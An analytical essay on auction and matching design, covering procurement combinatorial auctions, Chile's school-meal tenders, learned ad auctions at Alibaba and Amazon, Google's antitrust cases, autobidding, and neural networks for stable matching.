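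These totals also don't separate lower costs from lower supplier profits. Sandholm argues that the savings come from matching suppliers to jobs better, not from reducing their profit margins. That is plausible for trucks that no longer drive back empty, but testing it in general requires knowing the suppliers' costs, which they keep secret and have a reason to overstate.

### Why suppliers bid above cost

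Every sourcing auction in the 2022 survey pays winners what they bid, so suppliers have to bid above cost to make a profit.

Suppose two suppliers compete for a contract, and each has a cost drawn independently and uniformly from 100 to 140. If the rival bids halfway between its cost and 140, a bid of b wins with probability (140 − b)/20, for b between 120 and 140. A supplier with cost c then earns an average of

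(b − c)(140 − b)/20,

which is highest at b = (c + 140)/2. Bidding halfway is therefore the best reply to a rival who does the same. A supplier with a cost of 100 bids 120. With n suppliers the markup falls to (140 − c)/n, so against nine rivals the same supplier bids only 104.

The buyer does not necessarily pay more than in a truthful auction. With two suppliers, the winning bid averages 126.67, which is also what the buyer would pay on average if the lowest bidder won and received the other's bid. But suppliers do not bid their true costs. The auction can also be inefficient when suppliers differ, because a supplier that everyone expects to have low costs has reason to add a larger markup and will sometimes lose to a rival with higher costs.

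Buyers can benefit from a supplier's uncertainty about rival bids. Sandholm's chapter describes a metal auction in which the organizers knew that one supplier had much lower costs than the rest. They chose sealed bids so that this supplier, unable to see how little it needed to undercut the others, would bid lower to be safe.

CombineNet's software could also calculate VCG payments, which make truthful bidding optimal under fixed rules, but no customer wanted them. One reason is scenario navigation, which lets the buyer change the rules after seeing the bids. Suppose two suppliers truthfully bid 100 and 130 for a contract. VCG pays the winner 130, but a buyer who has seen the bids could add a price ceiling of 101 and pay only 101. Suppliers who expect this have no reason to bid truthfully. Under pay-as-bid, adding that ceiling would not change the winner's payment.

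### The price of requiring two suppliers

Buyers often require at least two winners so that one supplier's bankruptcy doesn't leave them without a source. Suppose supplier A bids 100 on each of two lots, while supplier B bids 104 on the first and 130 on the second. Without the rule, A wins both lots for 200. With the rule, B wins the first lot and A the second, for a total of 204. The solver calculates the rule's cost as 4, which seems a low price for protection against a supplier's bankruptcy.

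But B bid 104 when it thought it had to beat A. If B expects the rule, it can raise its first bid to 129 and still win that lot, because 129 + 100 is less than the 230 the buyer would pay for the opposite assignment. If B raises both bids, it can ask for even more.

A can do the same. With only two suppliers and two required winners, each is certain to win a lot, so neither has a reason to bid below the highest price the buyer will accept. The last row of the table assumes this price is 150. The third row adds a supplier C, which bids 112 on the first lot only.

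| What suppliers expect | B's bid on the first lot | Cost without the rule, same bids | Cost with the rule | Apparent cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects the rule | 104 | 200 | 204 | 4 |
| B expects it | 129 | 200 | 229 | 29 |
| B expects it, but C bids 112 | 111 | 200 | 211 | 11 |
| A and B both expect it and bid 150 on each lot | 150 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

In the last row, the rule appears to cost nothing because the suppliers have already raised all their bids, so the solver finds the same total with and without it. Yet the buyer pays 100 more than A originally asked for both lots. A comparison on fixed bids measures the rule's cost correctly only if suppliers would have bid the same with or without the rule. In this example, the comparison is most misleading when the rule harms the buyer most.

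The best protection is more bidders than required winners. C never wins anything, but its bid keeps B from going above 112.

A rule like this can also reduce prices over time. If A wins everything this year, B may leave the business, and A will have no competition next year. The solver's comparison covers only a single auction, so it leaves out this benefit too.

### School meals in Chile

Chile's government spends about $500 million a year on school meals for around 2.5 million children. It divides the country into about 100 areas and auctions three-year contracts for roughly a third of them each year. Firms can bid on packages of areas, and an integer program chooses the cheapest combination. To spread the work among suppliers, no firm may serve more than 16 percent of the national volume, and each auction and each region must have a minimum number of winners.

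Kim (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of Procurement Combinatorial Auctions*, estimated firms' costs by working backwards from their bids. In the example with two suppliers, a bid of 120 implies a cost of 2 × 120 − 140 = 100. Kim first estimated how rivals' bids varied, then looked for the costs that would make each firm's actual bids its most profitable ones. Firms submitted more than 2,000 bids each on average, too many to treat separately, so Kim assumed that markups depended mainly on the size of the package.

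| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms bidding | 20 | 16 |
| Government's annual payment | $70.5 million | $53.4 million |
| Winners' estimated annual cost | $67.2 million | $51.5 million |
| Winners' profit margin | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Extra cost compared with the cheapest allocation under the rules | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Extra cost from the national cap and minimum number of winners | 0.57% | 2.8% |

By these estimates, the auctions were close to efficient and left suppliers with modest profits. Kim also found that at least 70 percent of the discounts on packages reflected real savings from serving several areas together. *Measuring the Performance of Large-Scale Combinatorial Auctions*, a journal article on the same auctions, points out that a package discount need not reflect any savings, because firms can raise their bids on single items to make the package look like a bargain. In 2003, at least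 one firm used its advantage in some areas to win another area where it was not the cheapest supplier.

The estimates depend on the assumption that firms bid to maximize expected profit and judge their chances of winning well. For two firms with very low bids, the method produced negative costs for some packages, so Kim left both firms out. The government had already disqualified them over quality, but an auction that aimed only for the lowest price might have given them contracts. For the remaining firms, the profit margins matched the government's own estimates.

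The last row of the table is more informative than a comparison of bids because it uses estimated costs. It shows how much more the meals cost to produce when the work had to be spread out, but not whether the rules let firms charge higher markups, as B did. That risk was probably smaller in Chile than in the two-supplier example, since 20 firms competed in 2003 and at least nine had to win. In 2005, only 16 firms competed, nine had to win, and the rules cost more.

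Kim could not estimate the cost of the regional rule. One region had seven areas and required at least four winners, so a package of five areas could never win, and firms almost never bid on such packages. The data therefore don't show what those bids would have been, just as data from an auction with a reserve price don't show what bidders below it would have offered. Olivares, Weintraub and colleagues (2012) studied the same program in *Combinatorial Auctions for Procurement* and found that prices were significantly lower where more firms served nearby areas. Spreading contracts among firms may therefore save enough to offset its cost, but nobody has calculated the costs and benefits together for this program.

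Kim also calculated that VCG would have cost very close to what the government actually paid in both years. With this much competition, VCG would not have been extremely expensive, as a common objection says it can be when items are worth more together. The government therefore gave up truthful bids without getting lower prices in return.

Estimates of the program's total savings are much less certain. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues put them at $40 million a year in their 2022 draft and at around $100 million in the 2024 appendix. Kim's efficiency estimates don't show which figure is right, because they compare the auction with the best possible allocation, not with the system it replaced.

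Chile used the same kind of auction to buy electricity generating capacity between 2006 and 2010, with much worse results. Prices were high and varied widely between distribution areas, and the contracts covered too little of the demand. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report a consensus that the difficulty was balancing low cost against full coverage. The trouble was deciding how much each goal should count, and a better solver would not have helped with that.

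### Changing the rules after seeing the bids

Scenario navigation lets a buyer postpone that decision until it knows what each option would cost. A purchasing team rarely has one objective. Finance wants low cost, plant managers want few suppliers, and marketing wants deliveries on time. If the solver finds that a stricter delivery requirement adds 2 percent to the bill, the team can debate whether punctuality is worth that much. It can also review the resulting award and correct the objective before signing anything.

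The method also catches rules that contradict each other. Suppose a buyer allows at most two suppliers and caps each at 40 percent of the volume. Two suppliers can then deliver only 80 percent, so no allocation can cover the full volume and follow both rules. CombineNet offered two tools for such cases, and both let the buyer set a penalty for breaking each rule. The first found the allocation with the lowest total penalty. The second minimized the total penalty plus the purchase cost.

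These tools can give different answers. Suppose the penalty is $25,000 for using a third supplier and $1,000 for each percentage point by which any supplier exceeds the cap. An equal split between two suppliers exceeds the cap by a combined 20 points, for a penalty of $20,000. Before penalties, that split costs $1.03 million and using three suppliers costs $1 million. The first tool picks two suppliers because the penalty is lower. The second picks three because the total including penalties is lower, at $1.025 million instead of $1.05 million. Here again the penalty weights determine which goal takes priority, though the buyer can at least see both answers.

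During navigation, suppliers bid without knowing the objective. Sandholm acknowledges in his chapter that the mechanism is "not uniquely defined" for suppliers, and that one could argue it is not an auction at all. Price feedback also becomes unreliable, because the bid a supplier needs to win depends on rules the buyer has not yet chosen.

This uncertainty can raise prices even if the buyer never adds the rule that suppliers expect. Suppose supplier B knows A's bids of 100 and has a cost of 90 on the first lot. If B bids 99, it wins that lot with or without the two-winner rule and earns 9. If it bids 129, it wins only if the buyer imposes the rule, but then it earns 39. The higher bid earns B more on average when the chance of the rule is above 9/39, or about 23 percent. A buyer with a habit of adding such rules could therefore receive the higher bid.

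The buyer could commit to the rules in advance. Some CombineNet customers did this for quick auctions with only tens of items, which also made accurate price feedback possible. But they could no longer use the bids to learn what they wanted, and announcing a two-winner rule lets B know for certain that it is protected. Sandholm's chapter suggests a compromise in which the buyer may tighten the rules during the auction but not loosen them. This would give bidders some useful limits on the prices they need to beat, though B would still have to guess whether a two-winner rule was coming.

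Navigation therefore seems most useful when the buyer is unsure of its priorities and has many suppliers to choose from, because competition limits what each supplier can gain by guessing the rules. I expect the fixed-bid comparisons to be unreliable when there are only two or three suppliers.

### Automated buyers and rules in plain language

Byde and Vulkan, in another chapter of the handbook, describe an early laboratory experiment with AutONA, a program that bargained with several sellers at once over price and quantity. AutONA competed with three human buyers in a simulated market for memory chips at the technology company HP. In a test where chips were scarce, it bought 52 percent of its target quantity, while the human buyers bought between 82 and 89 percent of theirs. It paid an average of $182 per unit, compared with averages of $182 to $210 for the human buyers.

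AutONA got prices at least as good as any other buyer's, but filling the order mattered more. Its designers had assumed that no other buyers were competing for the same chips, so the program bargained slowly while sellers made deals with others. After the designers raised its opening offers and changed how it divided orders between sellers, it bought 80 percent of its target in a further test and paid $185, about the same as the human buyers.

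Current sourcing software is used for far larger purchases. Coupa (2026), which sells such software, says that its customers source a few billion dollars a week, and gives "at most three suppliers in France" as an example of a rule. Other companies want language models to enter these rules. Unit4, for instance, describes a tool that would let buyers state constraints and desired awards in plain language. This description comes from the vendor and is not evidence that buyers get better results.

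Such a tool would make rules easier to enter, but also easier to misread. "At most three suppliers in France" could mean suppliers based in France or suppliers that serve French factories. If the factories now buy from two French firms and four German ones, the rule changes nothing under the first reading, but the buyer has to drop three suppliers under the second. The solver would return an optimal award for either reading.

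CombineNet's older interface made this mistake less likely. The buyer picked a rule from a list of templates, chose which purchases it applied to, and then read the rule restated in ordinary words. A language model could restate its interpretation in the same way. The buyer could also run both readings through the solver to see which suppliers each would drop.

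## Advertising auctions tuned for revenue

An ad platform has no time to review each auction's result and change the rules, as a purchasing team can before it signs an award. At the peak of a shopping festival, Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, ran nearly a million ad auctions per second, according to *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021). Staff choose the objective in advance, and a trained model applies it to every page view.

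### From page view to price

When someone opens a page with ad slots, the platform runs an auction in a few milliseconds:

1. It collects the candidate ads, about 400 per request on Taobao.
2. A prediction model estimates how likely this person is to click on each ad.
3. The platform multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted click rate. The result is the ad's ranking score.
4. It drops ads that fall below the reserve price and fills the slots in order of score.
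5. An advertiser pays only if the person clicks. The price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its slot.

This format is the generalized second-price auction. *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three ads and two slots.

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score | Price per click | Expected revenue |
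|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 4.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 1.95 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.39 | not shown | 0 |

Ad 1 needs a score of 0.48 to stay ahead of the runner-up. At its click rate of 0.1, that takes a bid of 4.80, so its price depends on the runner-up's score. If the platform changes the scoring formula, it changes what winners pay, even if the same ads win.

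Learned parameters can enter through the click predictions, the scoring formula or the reserve.

Yahoo tested optimized reserve prices in 2008, before anyone used neural networks to set them. Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe the experiment in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (2011). They estimated the distribution of advertisers' values for a large number of search terms, then used Myerson's theory to replace a uniform reserve of 10 cents with a separate one for each term. Revenue rose substantially, in line with the theory, though a higher reserve also shuts out some advertisers.

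### Several goals at Alibaba

Zhang and colleagues built Deep GSP, which replaces the scoring formula with a neural network. Its objective is a weighted sum of measures such as revenue, clicks, orders and merchandise volume (the value of the goods shoppers buy). On August 1, 2020, they tested several versions on 1 percent of Taobao's traffic. The table gives changes per ad shown, compared with the ordinary auction.

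| Goals in the objective | Revenue | Clicks | Orders | Merchandise volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +5.2% | +3.1% | +0.8% | −2.0% |
| Revenue and clicks | −0.3% | +12.8% | +20.0% | +7.5% |
| Revenue and orders | 0.0% | +1.4% | +7.5% | +31.0% |
| Revenue and merchandise volume | +0.2% | +3.3% | +3.6% | +38.7% |
| All of these and additions to cart | +1.8% | +6.2% | +5.9% | +3.7% |

When the auction was tuned only for revenue, advertisers paid 5.2 percent more and sold 2 percent less, so their sales per unit of ad spending fell by about 7 percent. Adding merchandise volume to the objective removed nearly all of the revenue gain.

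Zhang and colleagues consider these results stable because Taobao gets millions of requests a day. But the version tuned for clicks raised orders by 20 percent, while the version tuned for orders raised them by only 7.5 percent. Either one day of testing was too short or training had not found the best rule for orders, and in both cases the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Deep GSP can also limit how much advertisers lose when the platform changes its objective. Training applies a large penalty if an advertiser's utility falls too far below its previous average. In a simulated switch from a revenue goal to a click goal, advertisers kept 64 percent of their utility without this limit. With a limit of 20 percent on losses, they kept 82 percent, and the platform reached 84 percent of the score it could otherwise have had. With no loss allowed, the platform reached only 73 percent.

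Liu and colleagues built a successor, Deep Neural Auction, which also takes account of the competing ads on the page. They trained it on 5 million records from a single day. In a two-week live test covering about a billion auctions, they adjusted the weights until revenue matched that of a common industry formula. At equal revenue, Deep Neural Auction produced 12 percent more clicks, 31 percent more orders and 16 percent more merchandise volume than the formula.

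A test against the ordinary auction ran for nearly two months and showed gains on every measure, including 5.7 percent in revenue and 14.5 percent in merchandise volume. Sales per unit of ad spending therefore rose by about 8 percent. This is reasonable evidence that advertisers gained along with Alibaba, although some shoppers might have bought the same goods without seeing an ad.

In both papers, the weights are inputs, so someone at Alibaba has to decide before training starts how much an advertiser's sale is worth relative to a yuan of revenue.

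### How Alibaba tested incentives

Finding the exact lowest winning bid would mean running the network many times, so Deep GSP approximates prices by treating the part of the score that multiplies the bid as a constant. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the system with a formula that raises the bid to the power 0.4 and the click rate to the power 0.7. With this formula, ads 1 and 3 win in the example above, and revenue rises from 0.87 to 1.33.

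Part of that increase comes from overcharging. Ad 1's advertiser pays 9.54 per click, although a bid of 8.89 would have kept the top slot. If the advertiser had bid 9 instead of 10, it would have kept the slot and paid 8.96, so the rule rewards bidding low. With exact prices, revenue would have been 1.24.

This shortcut affects the trained network much less than it affects the illustration. On Taobao's data, average prices were within about 1 percent of the exact ones. Zhang and colleagues also used a truthfulness score that is 0 when winners pay their own bids and 1 when the auction is truthful. Deep GSP scored between 0.98 and 0.99. The score measures the effect of tiny changes to a bid, so it can miss a large change that would be profitable. Zhang and colleagues computed it only for auctions with one slot.

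Deep Neural Auction avoids the shortcut because its score always rises with the bid and its formula can be run backwards to give the exact price. Advertisers can still gain a little by changing their bids, because some of the other inputs depend on past or present bids. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random bids for each advertiser on 1,000 page views, from zero to twice the original bid. None of these bids would have won an advertiser a better slot at an acceptable price. The average advertiser could have cut its payment by at most 0.04 percent when the objective was revenue, compared with 13 percent in an auction where winners pay their bids.

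These tests cover one auction at a time, but Alibaba updated Deep GSP every 15 minutes, so bids in one auction also affected scores in later ones. Bids have a similar effect when a seller uses past bids to set reserve prices.

To raise revenue, a more recent system allows advertisers some incentive to bid untruthfully. *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents JTransNet, a learned auction for ads that a shop and a brand pay for together. It earned 1.87 percent more than the previous rule in a month-long test on 40 percent of traffic, and the platform then adopted it fully. The paper argues that advertisers will bid truthfully anyway because finding the best lie takes too much effort. This argument is less convincing for advertisers who use bidding software than for shopkeepers who set bids by hand.

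### Raising the runner-up's score

In *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent*, Amazon researchers Jeunen, Stavrogiannis and colleagues (2023) adjust the scoring formula. Their stated aim is to raise revenue while keeping total value at its maximum and the auction truthful. Their main tool is squashing, which raises the predicted rate to a power α before multiplying it by the bid. An α below 1 gives the prediction less influence on the ranking.

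They illustrate it with three advertisers who pay per sale. Their bids are 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50, and their ads lead to a sale with probability 0.75, 0.90 and 0.50. The first ad creates the most value, 0.9375 per showing. Working through their formula gives these results:

| α | Winner | Revenue | Total value | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Ad 3 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| 0.45 | Ad 1 | 0.937 | 0.938 | almost 0 |
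| 1 (no squashing) | Ad 1 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.038 |
| 1.20 | Ad 1 | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.004 |
| 1.30 | Ad 2 | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.012 |

At α = 0.45 the right ad still wins, but the runner-up's score has risen so close to the winner's that the winner pays almost its full value. Total value stays at its maximum because the higher payment only moves value from the advertiser to the platform. With slightly more squashing, the wrong ad wins, and both revenue and total value fall by a fifth.

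On Amazon's auction records, the best single α raised estimated revenue by only 0.01 percent. A network that chooses α separately for each auction raised it by 1.10 percent, or by 1.25 percent with random noise added during training. The bids are not an input to the network, so an advertiser cannot change its own α by bidding untruthfully.

However, the training objective contains only revenue, with no constraint to keep total value at its maximum, and the table shows that α affects both revenue and total value. The revenue figures also come from replaying old auctions with predicted sales, assuming that the bids were truthful and would stay the same. Jeunen and colleagues did not run the auction live.

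A platform can also raise the runner-up's score by overestimating how often its ad will sell. The platform knows little about a new ad, so it starts with a guess and corrects it as sales come in. Suppose an established advertiser bids 2 per sale and its ad sells in 10 percent of showings, while a newcomer bids 1.50 and its ad would actually sell in 8 percent. With accurate predictions, the established advertiser wins and pays 1.20 per sale. If the platform guesses 12 percent for the newcomer, the price rises to 1.80. If it guesses 14 percent, the newcomer wins, and total value per showing drops from 0.20 to 0.12.

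*Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) measured this effect with data from a real platform. Starting guesses chosen for auction revenue were substantially higher than those chosen only for learning which ads work. A more optimistic method raised revenue by about another 25 percent, mainly because it gave high scores to ads that did not win. More exploration raised revenue but reduced efficiency. An advertiser who sees its price rise cannot tell whether the platform estimated a rival's quality honestly or tuned the estimate for revenue.

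### Google's search auctions in court

In August 2024 a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The court treated Google's prices as evidence of monopoly power, finding that it had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" (quoted in Israel, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*). It also found that the ads had become worse for advertisers, who received less information about the searches that triggered their ads and could no longer opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad for searches related to the chosen words.

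The opinion describes how Google raised prices through the auction. One method was a form of squashing that lifted the runner-up's score. Another randomly swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid higher. According to the court, Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal fluctuation. Google argued that its ads had become more valuable, so advertisers were getting more for their money.

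Google's auction had the right objective from Google's point of view, because the adjustments raised revenue as intended. If Alibaba also wanted shops to sell more, its revenue-only test had the wrong objective, because the rule reduced the shops' sales. A company has good reason to correct that kind of mistake by adding the missing goal. It has much less reason to correct a rule that benefits it at its customers' expense, so that correction has to come from competitors or a court.

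The court's remedies ruling, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), requires Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it cannot quietly fine-tune the auctions to raise prices. The ruling does not require Google to restore exact keyword matching. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

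### Google's rules for other websites

A second case concerned the software that places ads on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolized two markets, ad exchanges and the ad servers that websites use to sell space. The judge rejected a claim about a third market, tools for buying display ads, as Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* (2025) reports. Simpson Thacher's *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech* (2025) summarizes what the court found about three of Google's rules:

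- First Look let bids on Google's exchange, AdX, win before the ad server had considered other exchanges. A bid of 2 on AdX could win a slot for which another exchange would have paid 3.
- Last Look let AdX adjust its bid after seeing the best rival bid, in an auction that was sealed for everyone else. An AdX buyer willing to pay 5 could win with 3.01 against a rival bid of 3.
- Unified Pricing Rules stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

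The third rule can lower websites' revenue, even though it looks fair. Suppose half of a website's slots attract one AdX buyer with a value between 0 and 2, and the other half attract one buyer from a smaller exchange with a value between 0 and 1, with every value in each range equally likely. The website earns 0.375 per slot with separate minimum prices of 1 and 1/2, but at most 0.333 with a single minimum price, which it would set at 2/3. It earns less because the rule removes the handicap for strong bidders that Myerson's theory recommends.

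People at Google wrote these policies, so the case is evidence about an operator's incentives, not about rules learned by an AI. But rewarding an optimizer for AdX's profits would push it toward such policies if it could choose them.

The Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell AdX. Google offered instead to drop the Unified Pricing Rules, share AdX bids with rival ad servers, never rebuild First Look or Last Look, and accept a monitor for three years. It argued that these remedies would restore competition without disrupting other markets. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to order a sale and accepted remedies like those Google had offered, with some changes. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, notes that the court also declined to make Google publish the code that decides auctions in its ad server.

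The Department of Justice (2026) called the result substantial relief, citing a requirement that Google's products work closely with rivals' products. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that it changes very little. The department has left open whether it will appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

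### What a live test measures

Platforms usually judge a new auction rule by running it on a small share of traffic and comparing the revenue with that from the rest. Revenue changes immediately, but advertisers need time to notice higher prices, lower their bids or leave. In the squashing example, the tuned auction earns 0.937 per showing and leaves the winner almost no profit. If that advertiser leaves, the third ad wins and revenue drops to 0.651, compared with 0.75 after the same departure without squashing.

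A longer test does not always help. Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the platform moves a share s of its second-price auctions to a rule under which winners pay their own bid. Bidders cannot tell which rule applies, so a bidder with value v submits one bid b for both. Raising the bid slightly wins a few more auctions, each worth v − b, but also raises the price of every win under the new rule. These effects balance when v − b = s·b, so the equilibrium bid is v/(1 + s).

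| Share of auctions under the new rule | Bid at a value of 1 | Revenue, new rule | Revenue, old rule | Revenue overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.660 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.333 | – | 0.333 |

The new rule seems to double revenue at every stage of the test, even after bidders have fully adjusted. Yet the platform earns nothing extra, because lower bids reduce revenue in the comparison group by exactly as much as the test group gains. Daily budgets can have the same effect, since money an advertiser spends in the test can't be spent elsewhere.

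Alibaba's learned auctions should have less of this problem, because their prices stay close to the lowest winning bid, which gives advertisers less reason to lower their bids. But the tests on 1 percent of traffic would probably have missed it. Yahoo's experiment was better designed to detect it, because it changed the reserve price for whole search terms and advertisers could set a separate bid for each term.

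### Bidders who want volume

Many advertisers now give a program a budget or a target, such as a maximum average cost per sale, and it bids for them instead of having them set a bid for each click. Liu and colleagues describe such advertisers on Taobao as value maximizers, who want as many clicks or sales as possible within a limit on what they pay. They found that the standard model, in which a bidder maximizes value minus payment, does not fit these advertisers well.

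Whether an auction is truthful depends on this difference. Suppose the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second slot 80, all ads have equal click rates, and two rivals bid 9 and 1. An advertiser who values a click at 10 and bids truthfully wins the top slot and pays 9 per click, for a profit of 100. A bid of 5 would win the second slot at 1 per click, for a profit of 720. The generalized second-price auction is therefore not truthful for an advertiser who wants profit, though it is for one who wants the most clicks at no more than 10 each.

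This argument assumes a fixed limit for every auction, but a return target applies to total spending. Suppose two slots are sold in separate second-price auctions. Ann values the first at 10 and the second at 1, while Bob values only the second, at 10. Each wants to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. If both bid truthfully, Ann gets the first slot for free and Bob gets the second, for a total value of 20. But because Ann has spent nothing, she can afford to overpay for the second slot. If she bids 12, she wins it for 10, which brings her total value to 11, still above her spending. Bob cannot outbid her without paying 12 for something worth 10 to him, so he wins nothing and the total value falls to 11.

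Losses in such auctions have a limit. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) showed in *Autobidding with Constraints* that total value is always at least half of the highest possible. The proof for second-price auctions is short. Bidders with a return target have no reason to bid less than their value, because any slot they win below that price adds value and leaves room in the target. Now compare the outcome with the best allocation:

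- Where the right bidder wins, the auction achieves the full value of the slot.
- Where someone else wins, the winner pays at least the right bidder's bid, which is at least the value the slot would have had.

The value lost in the second case is therefore no more than total payments, which are no more than the total value achieved. So the best allocation is worth at most twice the actual one. No better guarantee is possible for this auction, because as Ann's value for the second slot in the example shrinks towards zero, the value of the actual allocation approaches half that of the best one.

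Advertisers may also have reason to give their programs a false target. If Bob claims that he would pay up to 1.3 times his value, his program can bid 13, and Ann's program can no longer afford the second slot. If Ann's program falls back to a bid of 1, Bob wins the slot for 1, well within his real target, but if it keeps bidding 12, he pays more than he wanted. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) studies incentives of this kind. A test that changes one bid in one auction, like those at Alibaba, would not find these incentives.

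## Allocation rules judged by fairness, stability or votes

Revenue is already a number, so an ad platform can give it to an optimizer directly. Public bodies that assign school places, clinics or donated livers usually charge nothing for them, and their goals, such as fairness or public consent, have no natural unit. Somebody must first invent a measure for the optimizer to use.

### Why no matching rule is both stable and truthful

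A matching rule pairs members of two groups, such as workers and firms, using everyone's ranking of the other side. A matching is stable if nobody has a partner they consider worse than having none, and no worker and firm would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Such a pair could ignore the result and match with each other instead.

The standard stable rule is deferred acceptance. Each worker applies to their favorite firm. Each firm holds on to its best applicant and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. The process ends when no firm rejects anyone.

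*Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching* (Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three workers and three firms, shown here with names added.

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Firm B | Firm C | Firm A |
| Bob | Firm B | Firm A | Firm C |
| Cal | Firm A | Firm C | Firm B |
| Firm A | Ann | Bob | Cal |
| Firm B | Bob | Cal | Ann |
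| Firm C | Cal | Ann | Bob |

Ann and Bob both apply to firm B, which keeps Bob, so Ann moves on to firm C. Cal goes to firm A, which ranked him last. But if firm A falsely reports that it would rather hire nobody than Cal, Cal applies to firm C. Firm C prefers Cal to Ann, so Ann goes to firm A, which ranked her first.

Other stable rules have the same problem. Only two matchings are stable here, the result of honest reports above and the one that firm A's lie produces. If a rule picks the first, firm A gains by rejecting Cal in its report, which leaves only the second stable. If a rule picks the second, Ann gains by reporting that she would rather have no job than work at firm A, which leaves only the first stable. Dubins and Freedman, and separately Roth, proved in the early 1980s that no rule can be stable and truthful for both sides. Deferred acceptance is truthful for the side that applies,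 which is enough for school admissions when the city sets each school's priorities.

Under random serial dictatorship, no participant can gain by lying about their preferences. The rule puts all the participants in a random order, and each one who is still free on their turn gets their favorite available partner. A participant's report has no effect before their turn, and on their turn an honest report gets them the partner they most prefer among those left. But Bob and firm B, who are each other's first choice, are matched only three-quarters of the time, and some participants may get partners they find unacceptable.

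### Networks between the two rules

Ravindranath and colleagues trained neural networks to find rules between these two. A network reads all the rankings and returns a probability for each possible pair. Its design rules out pairs that either side finds unacceptable. Training minimizes

λ × stability violation + (1 − λ) × regret.

To measure stability, the program turns rankings into evenly spaced values, so four acceptable partners are worth 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. For each worker and firm, it multiplies the amount the worker would gain from switching to that firm and the amount the firm would gain. Regret here is the most that a lie could raise a participant's chance of getting one of their top choices.

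The markets had four workers and four firms. Each participant had at most 120 possible rankings, counting "no partner" as an option, so the program could try every lie. These regret figures therefore avoid the search errors that made some auction networks look truthful. With ten participants on each side, each would have about 40 million rankings, too many to try in practice.

With λ = 0, the network had almost no regret but was about as unstable as random serial dictatorship. With λ close to 1, it came close to deferred acceptance. At intermediate values, when participants' tastes differed, some networks gave much less reason to lie than deferred acceptance and were almost as stable. When tastes were similar, some were much more stable than random serial dictatorship and gave only slightly more reason to lie. In both cases, these networks did better than choosing between the two older rules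 by lottery.

The choice of λ is hard to interpret because stability and truthfulness are measured in different units, so λ = 1/2 does not mean that they matter equally. The stability measure also differs from the usual meaning of stability because it depends on how much pairs would gain by leaving. A pair who would each gain 3/4 counts nine times as much as a pair who would each gain 1/4, although both pairs would leave. A network can therefore score well even if many pairs would gain slightly by leaving.

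### Sharing out envy and waste

Extra rules such as regional quotas can leave some markets with no stable matching, even if everyone is honest. In *MenuNet*, Sun and Yokoo (2026) studied school admissions in which schools may exceed their target sizes as long as the total excess stays within a limit. They split instability into envy, when a school admits someone with lower priority than a student who wanted the place, and waste, when a school could still take a student who wants to go there.

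Their network gives each student a menu that lists a probability of admission for every school, computed from the other students' preferences. The program then goes down the student's own list until a school admits them. Students have no reason to misreport, because their list doesn't change their menu and listing schools in their true order of preference gives the best result on average. Suppose a student values school X at 1 and school Y at 0.5, and the menu offers X with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.8. Listing X first is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, while listing Y first is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

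Training penalizes the average square of envy and waste, the amount that falls on the worst-off student, and the variance across students. The variance term is meant to spread the burden, but giving it too much weight can make the outcome worse. Suppose two students have envy of 0.1 and 0.3. Raising the first student's envy to 0.3 harms that student and helps nobody. It leaves the largest envy at 0.3, removes the variance of 0.01, and increases the average square from 0.05 to 0.09. The total penalty therefore falls if the variance counts more than four times as much as the average square.

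Sun and Yokoo tested the network in simulated markets with 100 to 2,000 students and ten schools with places for 60 percent of the students. It produced less envy than random serial dictatorship and less waste than deferred acceptance, and it spread both more evenly. Students' average welfare was slightly lower than under either of those rules.

The network also keeps schools within capacity only on average. If 100 students each have a 50 percent chance of admission to a school with 50 places, independent draws would overfill it 46 percent of the time. A city would have to coordinate the draws to prevent this. Even when a lottery is fair, some losers will envy the winners once they know the result.

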